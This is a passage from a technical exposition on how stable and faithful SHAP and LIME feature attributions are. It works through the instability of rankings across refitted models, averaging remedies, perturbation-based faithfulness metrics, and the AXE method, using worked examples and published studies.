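| 0.3 and −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 and 0.3 |
| −0.2 and 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.3 and 0.7 |

For example, from the first start, the model predicts 0.2 instead of 1 for a patient with x₁ = x₂ = 1. With a step size of 0.1, both weights therefore rise by 0.08, to 0.38 and −0.02.

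The two finished models give the same prediction for every patient. For a patient one unit above average on both features, the attributions are 0.7 and 0.3 in one model and 0.3 and 0.7 in the other, and each list is correct for its own model. Raising x₁ alone would raise the output by 0.7 in the first model and by 0.3 in the second. But x₁ and x₂ always vary together in the data, so more data of the same kind can't help us choose between the models.

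Real features are rarely exact copies, so the data usually favour one difference between the weights of two similar features, but only weakly. For a linear model with standardised features, *The Attribution Impossibility* shows that the curvature of the error is proportional to 1 minus the correlation along that difference, and to 1 plus the correlation along the sum of the weights. At a correlation of 0.98, as between worst perimeter and worst area, gradient descent corrects the difference 99 times more slowly than the sum. After 100 steps of size 0.1, the error in the sum has practically vanished, but 82% of the error in the difference remains.

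Longer training would remove this trace of the starting weights. But the best-fitting difference itself depends on which patients are in the sample, and its variance is 50 times what it would be for uncorrelated features. Concurvity creates a similar freedom in additive models.

A small penalty on squared weights would bring both weights in the exact-copy model close to 0.5, whatever their starting values. The explanation would then be reproducible, but only because the penalty favours equal weights. The data still contain no evidence that the features matter equally.

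Boosted trees have another source of arbitrariness, because each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that if the first tree happens to use perimeter instead of area, perimeter becomes slightly more useful to later trees, and its advantage grows. They tested this on five equally important features with correlations of 0.9. As they added trees to a single model, the top feature's share of the importance kept growing. The share didn't keep growing when they spread the same number of trees over independent models and averaged the attributions. A single model with about 15,000 trees gave the least reproducible rankings of all the methods they tried.

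### No single ranking fits every refit

The same three researchers turned this problem into a theorem, which they proved in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. It concerns rankings of features by their average absolute attribution, and *The Attribution Impossibility* defines three properties that people might want:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a larger attribution.
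- It is stable if it is the same for every refitted model.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. This has nothing to do with the "complete" attributions that add up to a difference in output.

The theorem assumes that for any two overlapping features, some model gives the first a larger attribution and some other model gives the second a larger one. Under this assumption, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable and complete. The two models with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 illustrate the proof:

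1. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other. Suppose it puts x₁ above x₂.
2. A stable ranking must keep this order for the second model.
3. The second model gives x₂ the larger attribution, so a faithful ranking must put x₂ above x₁. This is a contradiction, and starting with x₂ above x₁ leads to the same contradiction with the first model.

The definition of "faithful" is stricter than the argument needs. Taken literally, it makes even a tie unfaithful, because the model puts the features in order. Faithfulness and stability then contradict each other even if the ranking doesn't have to be complete. Choosing which of the three properties to give up makes sense if a faithful ranking only has to avoid reversing the model's order, because ties are then allowed and giving up completeness resolves the contradiction.

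An appendix to the paper fairly calls the bare logic "a one-line observation". It matters more whether equally good models really do rank features in opposite orders, and the paper argues from symmetry that they do. If two features are interchangeable in the population, swapping their roles in a model gives another model that is just as accurate, with the two attributions swapped. A training method that treats all columns alike is equally likely to produce either model, so each order should appear half the time.

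Few real features are perfectly interchangeable, and the theorem doesn't establish how often real rankings change. It also takes the attributions as given, so if SHAP gives a misleading picture of a model, a ranking that is "faithful" in this sense will too. The result is separate from the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns what anyone can infer from one model's attributions. *The Attribution Impossibility* describes their theorem as proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but SHAP has both.

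### How often Wisconsin rankings change

The usual measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs of refitted models that rank two features in opposite orders. The paper sometimes uses the same name for the share of models that disagree with the majority. If 12 of 20 models rank perimeter above area and 8 do the reverse, 96 of the 190 pairs of models disagree, so the flip rate is 51%, but the minority share is 40%. The main Wisconsin results evidently use the minority share, and they count a pair of features as unstable if that share exceeds 10%.

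In one experiment, researchers trained 20 small neural networks on the 30 Wisconsin features and explained each with KernelSHAP. They also explained a single network 20 times, drawing new replacement values for absent features each time, to find out how much of the instability came from KernelSHAP's random sampling.

| What changed between runs | Unstable pairs, out of 435 |
|---|---|
| Sampling only, with 50 replacement cases | 47 (11%) |
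| Sampling only, with 200 replacement cases | 18 (4%) |
| The network (20 fits) | 380 (87%) |
| The boosted-tree model (50 fits) | 162 (37%) |

Sampling noise can't account for most of the instability in the networks. Worst perimeter and worst area always kept the same order when only the sampling changed, but 8 of the 20 networks had them in the opposite order from the majority.

The 380 isn't purely the effect of random starting weights, because each new seed also changed which samples were used for training and which for testing. For boosted trees, the researchers also trained 50 models on one fixed split, and the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102. They conclude that about 63% of the instability comes from the training process itself. That figure is probably too high. The maximum flip rate in the fixed-split check was 51%, and a minority share can't exceed 50%, so the check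 must have counted the share of pairs of models that disagreed. On that measure, only three of the 50 models need to differ from the rest to pass the 10% threshold, compared with six when the minority share is used. The paper reports no fixed-split check for the networks.

The number of unstable pairs also depends on how the model is refitted, as well as on the data. In another test on boosted trees, random sampling of rows from the same training data gave 67 unstable pairs, and training on different 80% subsamples with a fixed seed gave 45.

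Overlap between features doesn't explain all the unstable pairs. The paper's groups of correlated features contain 301 of the 435 pairs (69.2%), so at least 79 of the 380 unstable pairs must join features from different groups. In some of these, both features may matter so little that small random changes can reverse their order.

Correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable either. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but their flip rate is 2% because one is clearly more important. In data on 32,581 loans, three pairs of features with correlations of 0.5 to 0.86 were all stable. The unstable pairs in the Wisconsin data combine high correlation with similar importance, and several are near the top of the ranking. According to the code repository for *The Attribution Impossibility*, 50 refits produced 24 different versions of the top three features.

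### How common the problem is

The researchers also surveyed 77 public datasets, fitting 20 boosted-tree models to each. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one correlated pair of features was unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

*The Attribution Impossibility* describes 68% as a conservative estimate because 20 models are too few to detect many borderline pairs. But the survey counted a dataset if it had even one unstable pair, which pushes the figure up. A pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of passing the threshold by luck, so a dataset with 100 such pairs would have seven or eight false alarms on average. The survey shows that instability is common, but not that most of the important rankings in these datasets are unstable.

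In simulations, class imbalance and missing values, both common in medical data, made the problem worse. With equal numbers of positive and negative cases, 7 of 20 overlapping pairs were unstable, but all 20 were unstable with one positive case for every five negative ones. In another simulation, removing 10% of values at random raised the number of unstable pairs from 12 to 20.

### Averaging over many fits

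The proposed remedy is to train many models independently and average their attributions. Suppose that the gap between two features' attributions averages Δ over all possible refits and has a standard deviation of σ. The average over M models has a standard deviation of σ/√M, so a larger M makes it less likely that the features come out in the wrong order. To keep that chance below 5%, the modeller needs roughly:

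M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

On synthetic data with groups of five overlapping features, the paper reports that averaging 25 models brought the rate of flips within groups below 1%. Averaging worked less well in a second synthetic test, where single models had flip rates of 16% to 19% and averages of 25 models still had rates of 3% to 4%. Repeating the SHAP calculation on resampled data for a single model didn't help, because it leaves the model's arbitrary choices in place.

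The hardest Wisconsin pair needs many more models. For worst perimeter and worst area, Δ/σ is about 0.15, which gives M ≈ 120. These are the measured flip rates for boosted trees:

| Models averaged | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 44.8% | 46.6% | 43.8% | 45.2% | 29.8% | 0% |

The zero at the end is misleading because there were only 50 models, which gives only one possible average of 50 and nothing to compare it with. By the researchers' formula, a new set of 50 would still put the features in the wrong order about 14% of the time.

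If two features are exactly interchangeable, averaging cannot determine which ranks higher. The gap between their averages shrinks as M grows, but either feature is equally likely to come out ahead. The analyst has to choose how small a gap counts as a tie.

In a more elaborate version of the method, Caraker and colleagues train 200 boosted-tree models with random settings. They let each tree use only 10% to 50% of the features, so that different models rely on different members of an overlapping group. They discard the less accurate models, keep up to 30 that use the features in very different ways, and average their SHAP values. On the Wisconsin data, this raised the agreement between repeated runs' rankings from 0.376 to 0.925, where 1 is perfect. Simply retraining with new seeds and averaging reached about 0.86, and on synthetic data it did as well as the full method. Most of the benefit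 evidently comes from averaging over independent models, which is easy to do with any small network.

### Which model does an average describe?

Averaging the attributions doesn't change the model that a hospital or lender uses. If the deployed model has weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the averaged explanation of 0.5 and 0.5 is wrong about it. A reader relying on that explanation would expect the output to rise by 0.5 if x₁ rose by one unit and x₂ stayed the same, but it would rise by 0.7.

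The paper distinguishes explaining a particular model from explaining what a training method tends to learn, and recommends its averages for the second purpose. For debugging a deployed model, it recommends showing that model's own SHAP values next to the average, with a warning about instability. This is sensible, but it means averaging avoids the conflict between faithfulness and stability by explaining the training method instead of the particular model.

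The distinction matters most when a person is entitled to a reason for a decision. In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and five overlapping income features, researchers trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the top reason for rejection depended on the model. Averaging across the models gave every applicant a stable top reason. But for each applicant in that 43.2%, the averaged reason differed from the top reason of at least one model, and it would have been false if the lender had used that model.

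One solution is to deploy a model that averages the networks' scores, as well as averaging their attributions. Shapley values are linear, so if a hospital uses the mean score of 25 networks, the attributions for that score are exactly the mean of the 25 networks' attributions, as long as they all use the same baseline. The explanation is then faithful and more reproducible, and running 25 small networks takes little compute.

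This works only for signed attributions. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* averages signed values, but *The Attribution Impossibility* averages absolute values. If a feature contributes +1 to a patient's score in one network and −1 in another, the average absolute value is 1, although the feature contributes nothing to the combined score.

### When models of different kinds give the same answer

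Refitting can also mean switching to another kind of model. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets. For each dataset and each of three seeds, the study did the following:

1. It trained all five models with default settings.
2. It kept the test cases that all five put in the same class, which were 68.3% of cases on average.
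3. It computed SHAP values for those cases and measured how similarly each pair of models ranked the features.

This gave 93,510 comparisons. In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. Even among the top three features, 76.8% of pairs differed in at least one. In data on reoffending, the main reason for a high-risk prediction was prior convictions with XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, and age with logistic regression.

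Thackshanaramana describes these models as having "identical predictive behavior" and concludes that models can agree on every prediction but differ in their explanations. The experiment doesn't show this, because two models can put a case in the same class without being the same function. Suppose one model's score is x₁, another's is x₂, and both predict "high risk" when the score is above zero. At (1, 1) they agree, and with a baseline of zero their attributions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are both correct. At (1, −1) they give opposite answers, but step 2 would have discarded that case. On nearly a third of the study's test cases, at least two of the models disagreed, so the models were not equivalent.

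The paper's mathematics supports this reading. One of its lemmas relies on SHAP's implementation invariance, which means that if two models were the same function, exact SHAP values computed in the same way would be identical. Its main theorem states that the gap between trees and linear models persists with unlimited data if the features interact. That is plausible because a linear model can't represent an interaction, so the two models learn different functions. But the paper is wrong to claim that interactions are necessary, because even with only one feature, a tree can learn y = x² and a straight line can't.

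Some of the measured gap may come from the explanation software. The study used TreeSHAP for the tree-based models and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, and the two programs may differ in their output scale or in how they treat absent features. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for all the models, on five of the datasets, the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. The paper attributes this to LIME's linear approximation, which is possible, but using one method for both kinds of model could also explain it.

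Thackshanaramana ran a further experiment to rule out chance in training. On a fixed split, two XGBoost models with different seeds had a rank correlation of exactly 1.000, while the correlation between XGBoost and logistic regression was 0.369. Thackshanaramana calls this the paper's central result and concludes that training variance explains none of the gap. But XGBoost by default uses every row and column for every tree, and *The Attribution Impossibility* reports that 50 models trained this way were identical regardless of seed, so the two XGBoost models compared here were almost certainly identical too.

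Neural networks, whose seeds do matter, gave different results. Explanations from pairs of networks had an average correlation of only 0.552, and 34.4% of comparisons were below 0.5. The average correlation between a network and a tree was only slightly lower, at 0.509. Thackshanaramana concedes that this complicates the account. For small networks, random starting weights seem to affect the explanation nearly as much as the choice between a network and a tree.

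Choosing a model for its accuracy also determines which features appear in its explanations, so two lenders can give the same applicant different reasons, each true of that lender's own model.

### A refitting check, step by step

The procedure below combines the two Caraker papers' recommendations with corrections for the problems above.

**1. Grouping overlapping features.** *The Attribution Impossibility* suggests grouping features with correlations above 0.5. This can produce groups too large to be useful. In its grouping of the Wisconsin features, 69.2% of feature pairs fall within a group, which is possible only if a single group contains 25 of the 30 features. A cytologist would learn more from groups formed with a higher threshold, or from Li and colleagues' families of features.

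**2. Measuring the explainer's own noise.** In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) run an explainer 50 times on the same case and model and measure how much the features' scores overlap. They find the largest k for which the top k features are clearly separated. With random forests, SHAP did at least as well as LIME on this measure for all 50 test cases in two datasets, and for 74% and 96% of cases in two others. If the scores overlap even with the model fixed, the explainer needs more samples before refitting is worthwhile.

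**3. The modeller should decide what to vary before refitting.** Refitting with new seeds on the same data measures the effect of chance in training. Refitting on new samples of patients also shows whether the explanation would survive a new study. Either way, the modeller should keep the explained cases and the baseline fixed, and check that the refitted models actually differ. The sample code in *The Attribution Impossibility* changes only XGBoost's seed, so with default settings it would train 25 identical models and report perfect stability.

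**4. Compute the flip rate for each pair.** Five fits can reveal the worst problems, and 20 or more give a usable estimate. The paper instead recommends a test statistic, Z, which is the average gap between two features divided by its standard error, and treats a pair as stable if Z is at least 1.96. But Z grows with the number of models. With 25 models, a Z of 1.96 means the average gap is 0.39 standard deviations, so about 35% of single models would still reverse the order. The flip rate is therefore a better guide to how far to trust the ranking from one model, though Z is useful for checking an averaged ranking.

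**5. Report groups or ties where the order isn't reliable.** Here are five Wisconsin pairs, with flip rates from the 50 boosted-tree models:

| Features | Correlation | Flip rate | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter, worst area | 0.98 | 48% | tie |
| Mean concavity, mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% | tie |
| Worst radius, worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% | tie |
| Mean radius, mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% | tie |
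| Mean area, mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% | the order |

A group's total attribution is often more stable than its members' separate attributions. In the exact-copy example, the weights add up to 1 from any starting point. Starting weights of 1.5 and −1.5 would end at 2 and −1, which still add up to 1, but their absolute values add up to 3. A modeller should therefore add up the group's signed contributions for each patient first, and take absolute values only when averaging over patients.

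**6. Individual cases are worth checking separately, because a ranking that is stable on average can still be unstable for a particular patient.** Thackshanaramana proposes scoring each case by the average rank correlation between several models' explanations of it. When the score from four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed 89.2% of the time, and when it was below 0.5, the fifth agreed 34.1% of the time. Four of the five models were tree-based, so a high score mainly predicts agreement among tree-based models.

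When a patient's score is low, the deployed model's own attribution may still be faithful, and it is the right one to show when explaining how that model reached its prediction. But it isn't good evidence about the disease, because an equally accurate model could have produced a different attribution. Even when the score is high, all the models may have learned the same misleading pattern, as they could with asthma in the pneumonia data.

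## Testing an explanation by changing the inputs

An attribution can stay the same across every refit and still be wrong about the model a hospital uses. Because nobody knows the correct attribution for a real network, most faithfulness tests change some of the input features and check whether the output responds as the explanation implies. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) collected 362 publications on automatic ways to evaluate explanations, sorted the methods into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use.

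### A deletion curve by hand

Take the model f = 3a + 2b + c at (1, 1, 1), where the output is 6, and use 0 as each feature's baseline. Suppose an explanation ranks a first, b second and c third. A deletion test resets the features to the baseline in that order and records the output at each step, which gives 6, 3, 1 and 0. Joining these points with straight lines gives a falling curve, and the area under it is:

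(6 + 3)/2 + (3 + 1)/2 + (1 + 0)/2 = 7

The reverse order gives 6, 5, 3 and 0, with an area of 11. A smaller area is better because the output falls sooner when the important features go first. The average area over all six possible orders is 9, so a ranking that scores about 9 is no better than a random one. A variant called AOPC (area over the perturbation curve) instead averages how far the output has fallen from its starting value, so higher is better. It gives 3.5 for the first order and 2.5 for the reverse.

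An insertion test starts with every feature at its baseline and restores them one at a time, in order. A larger area under the outputs is better. Here the outputs are 0, 3, 5 and 6, which give an area of 11, compared with 7 for the reverse order. Insertion adds nothing new in this example because the model is a plain sum, but the two tests can disagree when features interact.

### Six more tests on the same model

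Deletion and insertion curves use only the order of the features. Other tests use a set of top features or the attribution values. In the table, the attributions are 3, 2 and 1, the only top feature is a, and noise moves a feature up or down by 0.1.

| Test | Procedure | Result | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Reset the top features and measure the fall in output | 3 | higher |
| Sufficiency | Keep the top features, reset the rest and measure the fall | 3 | lower |
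| Prediction gap on important features (PGI) | Add small random noise to the top features and average the size of the change in output | 0.3 | higher |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) | Do the same to all the other features | 0.2 | lower |
| Faithfulness correlation | Reset many random sets of features, all of the same size, and correlate the falls with the summed attributions | 1 | higher |
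| Infidelity | Change the inputs, predict each change in output from the attributions, and average the squared errors | 0 | lower |

For a set of changes I to the inputs, the formula for infidelity is:

infidelity = average of (sum of attribution × change − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

The last two tests, faithfulness correlation and infidelity, can disagree. If the test resets one feature at a time, doubling the attributions to 6, 4 and 2 leaves the correlation at 1 but raises infidelity from 0 to 4.67. The correlation can also be 1 when an attribution has the wrong sign. The attributions 1, 0 and −1 falsely imply that c lowers the output. But if the test resets two features at a time, the output falls by 5, 4 and 3 while the summed attributions are 1, 0 and −1, so the two sets of numbers are still perfectly correlated.

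Removal with retraining, usually called ROAR, changes the model as well as the inputs. The tester resets the top-ranked features for every patient in the data, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy drops. A large drop supports the ranking.

### One explanation, opposite verdicts

The function f = max(a, b) could represent an alarm that sounds if either of two findings is present. At (1, 1), again with a baseline of 0, resetting either input alone leaves the output at 1. Every deletion order gives outputs of 1, 1 and 0, so the curve is the same for every ranking.

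An explanation that names only a gets the worst possible score for comprehensiveness (0), because removing a changes nothing. It also gets the best possible score for sufficiency (0), because a alone keeps the output at 1. For f = min(a, b), where both findings have to be present, the same explanation gets the best possible comprehensiveness score, because removing a drops the output to 0. It gets the worst possible sufficiency score, because keeping only a also drops the output to 0.

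The result of an infidelity test also depends on how many features it resets at once. Feature ablation is an attribution method that resets one feature at a time and measures the fall in output. For max(a, b), it assigns 0 to each feature, while the Shapley values are 0.5 each. Feature ablation has the lower error if the test resets single features (0 against 0.25), but the Shapley values have the lower error if it resets both together (0 against 1).

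*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) presents a four-feature model for which three tests each rank a different explanation first. The model outputs 20 when all four features are present, and adding a feature never lowers the output. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests use each explanation's top two features.

| Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
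|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

They argue that such tests measure different things. A list of top features can mean "the prediction depends on these" or "these are enough for the prediction", and calling the list "faithful" doesn't specify which. The max example supports them, because its two verdicts on input a correctly answer different questions. But some disagreements between tests occur because a test is faulty.

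### Impossible patients and shared baselines

Resetting one feature alone creates the same unrealistic cases as independent replacement does in SHAP. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal for every real patient, and a network has learned f = x₁ + 5|x₁ − x₂|. For real patients, the second term is zero and the output is x₁. At (1, 1) the output is 1. Resetting only x₂ to 0 raises it to 6, and resetting only x₁ to 0 raises it to 5. Both curves therefore mostly measure the network's output for patients who can't exist. Resetting the two features together gives 0, which is also the output for a real patient with those values, so overlapping features should be reset in one step.

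A test can unfairly favor an explainer by repeating its calculation. Suppose a test resets features one at a time and correlates the resulting drops in output with the attributions. If feature ablation uses the same baseline, its attributions are those same drops, so the correlation has to be 1. For f = max(a, b) + c at (1, 1, 1), feature ablation attributes 0 to a, 0 to b and 1 to c. It gets a perfect score even though half of the output comes from a and b.

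### What retraining measures

ROAR avoids one of these problems by training a new model on data that includes the reset values, so they are no longer outside what the model was trained on. But the new model's accuracy is evidence about that model rather than the original one, which the explanation describes.

Suppose a model relies entirely on x₁, and the data also contain a near-copy, x₂. A faithful attribution gives all the credit to x₁. When ROAR removes x₁ and retrains, the new model uses x₂ instead and loses almost no accuracy. x₁ therefore appears unimportant in the test, although the original model used nothing else. In the Wisconsin data, a retrained model could likewise use worst area in place of worst perimeter.

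Removing all the size features at once would prevent the switch, but the result would apply only to the group. ROAR is better suited to deciding which columns a future model can do without. Yan and colleagues used refitting this way when they dropped 22 features from their model of falls. Retraining a small model takes little compute, so there is little reason to run the test with only one random seed.

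### LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared three explainers on 32 public classification datasets with 4 to 1,776 features. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost model on each dataset. Where possible, they chose five cases per class that all three models classified correctly and five that all three got wrong.

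They used five metrics. Faithfulness Estimate changes features and correlates the changes in output with the attributions. Selectivity is the area under a deletion curve. Average and maximum sensitivity measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Complexity measures how widely an explanation spreads attribution across the features.

Pereira and colleagues sorted the results into ten bands by the models' F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy. The table gives the lowest and highest band averages for correctly classified cases. The paper prints Faithfulness Estimate with its sign reversed, and the table shows it with the original sign.

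| Metric | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Estimate (higher is better) | −0.082 to 0.284 | 0.276 to 0.566 | 0.809 to 0.944 |
| Selectivity (lower is better) | 0.299 to 0.632 | 0.291 to 0.634 | 0.280 to 0.635 |
| Average sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.118 to 0.454 | 0.985 to 1.399 | 0.067 to 0.641 |

Feature ablation has by far the best score in the first row, but Pereira and colleagues suspect that the score is inflated because the metric works much like feature ablation itself. The second row supports their suspicion, since the three explainers' averages on deletion curves differ by at most 0.041 within any band. The benchmark has no random ranking for comparison, so these similar scores could mean that all three explainers are good or all three are poor.

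LIME's low score may be partly due to comparing slopes with changes in output. Suppose f = 3a + 2b, with a = −1, b = 1 and a baseline of 0. LIME's slopes, 3 and 2, are correct. But resetting a to the baseline raises the output by 3 and resetting b lowers it by 2, so the falls are −3 and 2, and their correlation with the slopes is −1. If the benchmark used LIME's slopes directly, it penalised LIME for reporting slopes rather than contributions. Pereira and colleagues instead point to LIME's sensitivity to neighbourhood size, which could also contribute.

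The sensitivity scores also need careful interpretation. Kernel SHAP used only 200 random samples per explanation, so some of its instability is probably sampling noise. An explanation that was identical for every patient would get a perfect score of 0.

The study mainly concludes that a dataset's properties affect explanation quality more than the model's predictive success does. The evidence that predictive success matters less is reasonable, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. Selectivity hardly differed between correctly and wrongly classified cases, although faithfulness tended to be lower for the wrong ones, especially with LIME.

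The evidence that dataset properties are the main cause is weaker. The strongest correlation, 0.71, is between the number of features and complexity. The highest possible complexity is the natural logarithm of the number of features, about 1.4 for 4 features and 7.5 for 1,776, so some of that correlation comes from how the metric is defined. Faithfulness and average sensitivity were only weakly to moderately related to the number of features.

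### Testing with real cases only

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, reject perturbation tests and propose a method called AXE that uses only real cases. They also reject comparisons with a supposedly correct explanation, because for most real models nobody has one. AXE works like this:

1. For one case, take the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring signs.
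2. Find the k cases in the data that are most similar to it on those features alone.
3. Use the model's predictions for these neighbours to guess its prediction for the case.
4. Repeat this for every case and report the share of correct guesses.

For example, if the explanation for one patient names glucose and body mass index, AXE finds other patients with similar values for both. If the model classifies most of them as diabetic, AXE predicts that it classifies the first patient as diabetic too.

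The follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), sets out the objection to perturbation tests in more detail. An explanation of one patient's prediction shouldn't depend on how the model treats artificial patients with similar input values. A perturbation test also assumes one way of measuring sensitivity. With a suitable choice of perturbation, PGI can reproduce SHAP or LIME exactly and give that explainer a perfect score.

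The paper extends AXE to a Rashomon set, a group of models that make similar predictions. Two such models should get different explanations if they use different features on real cases, but the same explanation if they differ only on unrealistic inputs.

Rawal and colleagues tested this with a known attack on explainers. The attacked models use a protected feature, race or gender, to classify real people, but switch to a harmless "foil" feature on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. They wrote one explanation that named the protected feature and others that named a foil, and checked which scored higher. Across ten attacked models in lending and criminal justice, PGI failed to rank the protected-feature explanation first for three models, and PGU failed for seven. AXE ranked it first for all ten, with scores between 0.955 and 1.000, compared with 0.68 to 0.77 for the foil explanations.

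The result is good evidence that the same trick can defeat both explainers and the perturbation tests meant to check them. But it was a fairly easy test for AXE, because each model relied on a single feature and the foils' scores suggest that they carried little information about the model's predictions. AXE measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, not whether the model uses it. If a model used only x₁ and the explanation named x₂, a near-copy of x₁, AXE would score the false explanation almost as highly as the true one. A lender whose model used race could pass the test by naming neighbourhood instead, if the two were closely correlated.

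Interactions between inputs are also a problem. Like Li and Ting's method, AXE detects nothing in XOR when it uses one input at a time (n = 1), but it works with two (n = 2).

### Do the metrics agree with one another?

One way to test a metric is to damage an explanation deliberately and check whether the metric gives it a worse score. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) did this on 13 real datasets in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They turned each explanation into one curve per feature, then shuffled the heights along each curve, which kept the sizes of the effects but assigned them to the wrong feature values. The table shows how often each metric scored the intact explanation as better than the shuffled one, where guessing would give 50%.

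| Metric | Intact explanation scored better |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 99.8% |
| Maximum sensitivity | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | 29.1% |
| Complexity | 28.3% |

Complexity and sparseness measure only how concentrated an explanation is, so their failure mainly shows that nobody should use them to judge faithfulness. Infidelity's failure is more surprising. Selbæk and Hammer explain that infidelity depends mostly on the sizes of the attributions, which shuffling preserves.

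Units may again be part of the reason, because their test added small amounts of noise and infidelity multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature. For f = 2x at x = 3 with a baseline of 0, the correct contribution is 6. If x changes by 0.1, the predicted change in output is 6 × 0.1 = 0.6, but the actual change is 0.2. With small noise, infidelity tests whether attributions match slopes, so a correct list of contributions can fail.

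Selbæk and Hammer also propose their own test, which adds up an explanation's curves for new patients and measures how much of the variation in the model's outputs the totals reproduce. SHAP's curves reproduced 80% and LIME's 54%, though rescaling LIME's curves raised its figure to 76%. The test uses real patients, but its score can't reflect how well an explanation describes interactions. It detected shuffled curves 99.5% of the time, about as often as faithfulness correlation did.

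*DocXEval* (2026) found the same split between metrics in a different field, using models that process documents. AOPC, faithfulness correlation and sufficiency ranked explainers in similar orders, while infidelity's ranking was unrelated to the others. The agreement is only moderately reassuring, because metrics that all reset features can share the same fault.

Different explanations can also get similar fidelity scores. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) describes a prediction task on clinical trials where two explainers ranked the database columns differently but scored nearly the same.

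### Matching the test to the claim

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues use this rule to show why the choice of test depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 each to short credit history and high credit use, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and enquiries.

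That notice is correct about shares of the score. But if the record of credit use contained an error, correcting it would lower the score by 4, more than fixing either of the named reasons. The applicant wouldn't know to check it. Ranking reasons by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but fail when either of two faults is enough for the full penalty, as in max(a, b). The lender has to decide what "principal reason" means before anyone can test whether the notice is faithful.

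| Claim | Suitable test | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction depends on these features | Comprehensiveness or a deletion curve | Reset overlapping features together |
| These features are enough for the prediction | Sufficiency or an insertion curve | Check that the remaining values form a realistic patient |
| Small changes in the other features hardly matter | PGU | Keep the noise within realistic limits |
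| Sets of features with larger total attributions have larger effects | Faithfulness correlation | Check signs and sizes separately |
| The attributions predict how much the output will change | Infidelity | Match the changes to the attribution's units and baseline |
| The curves describe the model across many patients | Selbæk and Hammer's test | Check interactions separately |
| These features predict the model's output for real patients | AXE | Don't conclude that the model uses them |
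| A new model would lose accuracy without these features | ROAR | Remove near-copies together |

Whichever test someone chooses, they should also run it on random rankings. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* for three hospital prediction tasks and three networks, using a score that combined comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Integrated gradients and SHAP scored better than the random explanation in all nine combinations of task and network, while LIME scored worse in three. These networks were much larger than a typical model with named features, but the comparison is just as easy for a small model.

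## Checking the explainer where the right answer is known

A known-answer test, unlike a perturbation test, uses data or a model built so that the correct attribution is known beforehand. The correct attribution can be derived from the rule that generated the data or from the model's own formula, and the two answers can differ.

Suppose someone generates data with the rule y = 2x₁, adds some random error to y, and includes a column of pure noise, x₂. A network trained on a small sample might learn f = 1.9x₁ + 0.3x₂, because x₂ happened to match some of the errors. For a case with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and a baseline of 0, the two answers are:

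from the data's rule: 2 and 0

from the model's formula: 1.9 and 0.3

A test of faithfulness has to take the right answer from the model's formula, not from the data's rule. Scoring against the data's rule would penalize an explainer that returns 1.9 and 0.3, even though those values describe the network exactly, and would give a perfect score to one that returns 2 and 0, which isn't what the network computes.

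In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) make the same distinction between "controlled data checks" and "white box checks". They also describe tests that compare explanations with features people have marked as important, and point out that these tests measure plausibility.

Earlier tests used both kinds of answer. In 2020, Sippy, Bansal and Weld proposed data staining, which trains a model to rely on a planted feature and checks whether the explainer finds it. XAI-Bench, from 2021, generates data with a known distribution, so a tester can accurately compute a model's conditional Shapley values and compare an explainer's estimates with them. This tests the estimates well, but it assumes that Shapley values are the right answer.

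### Three synthetic tasks

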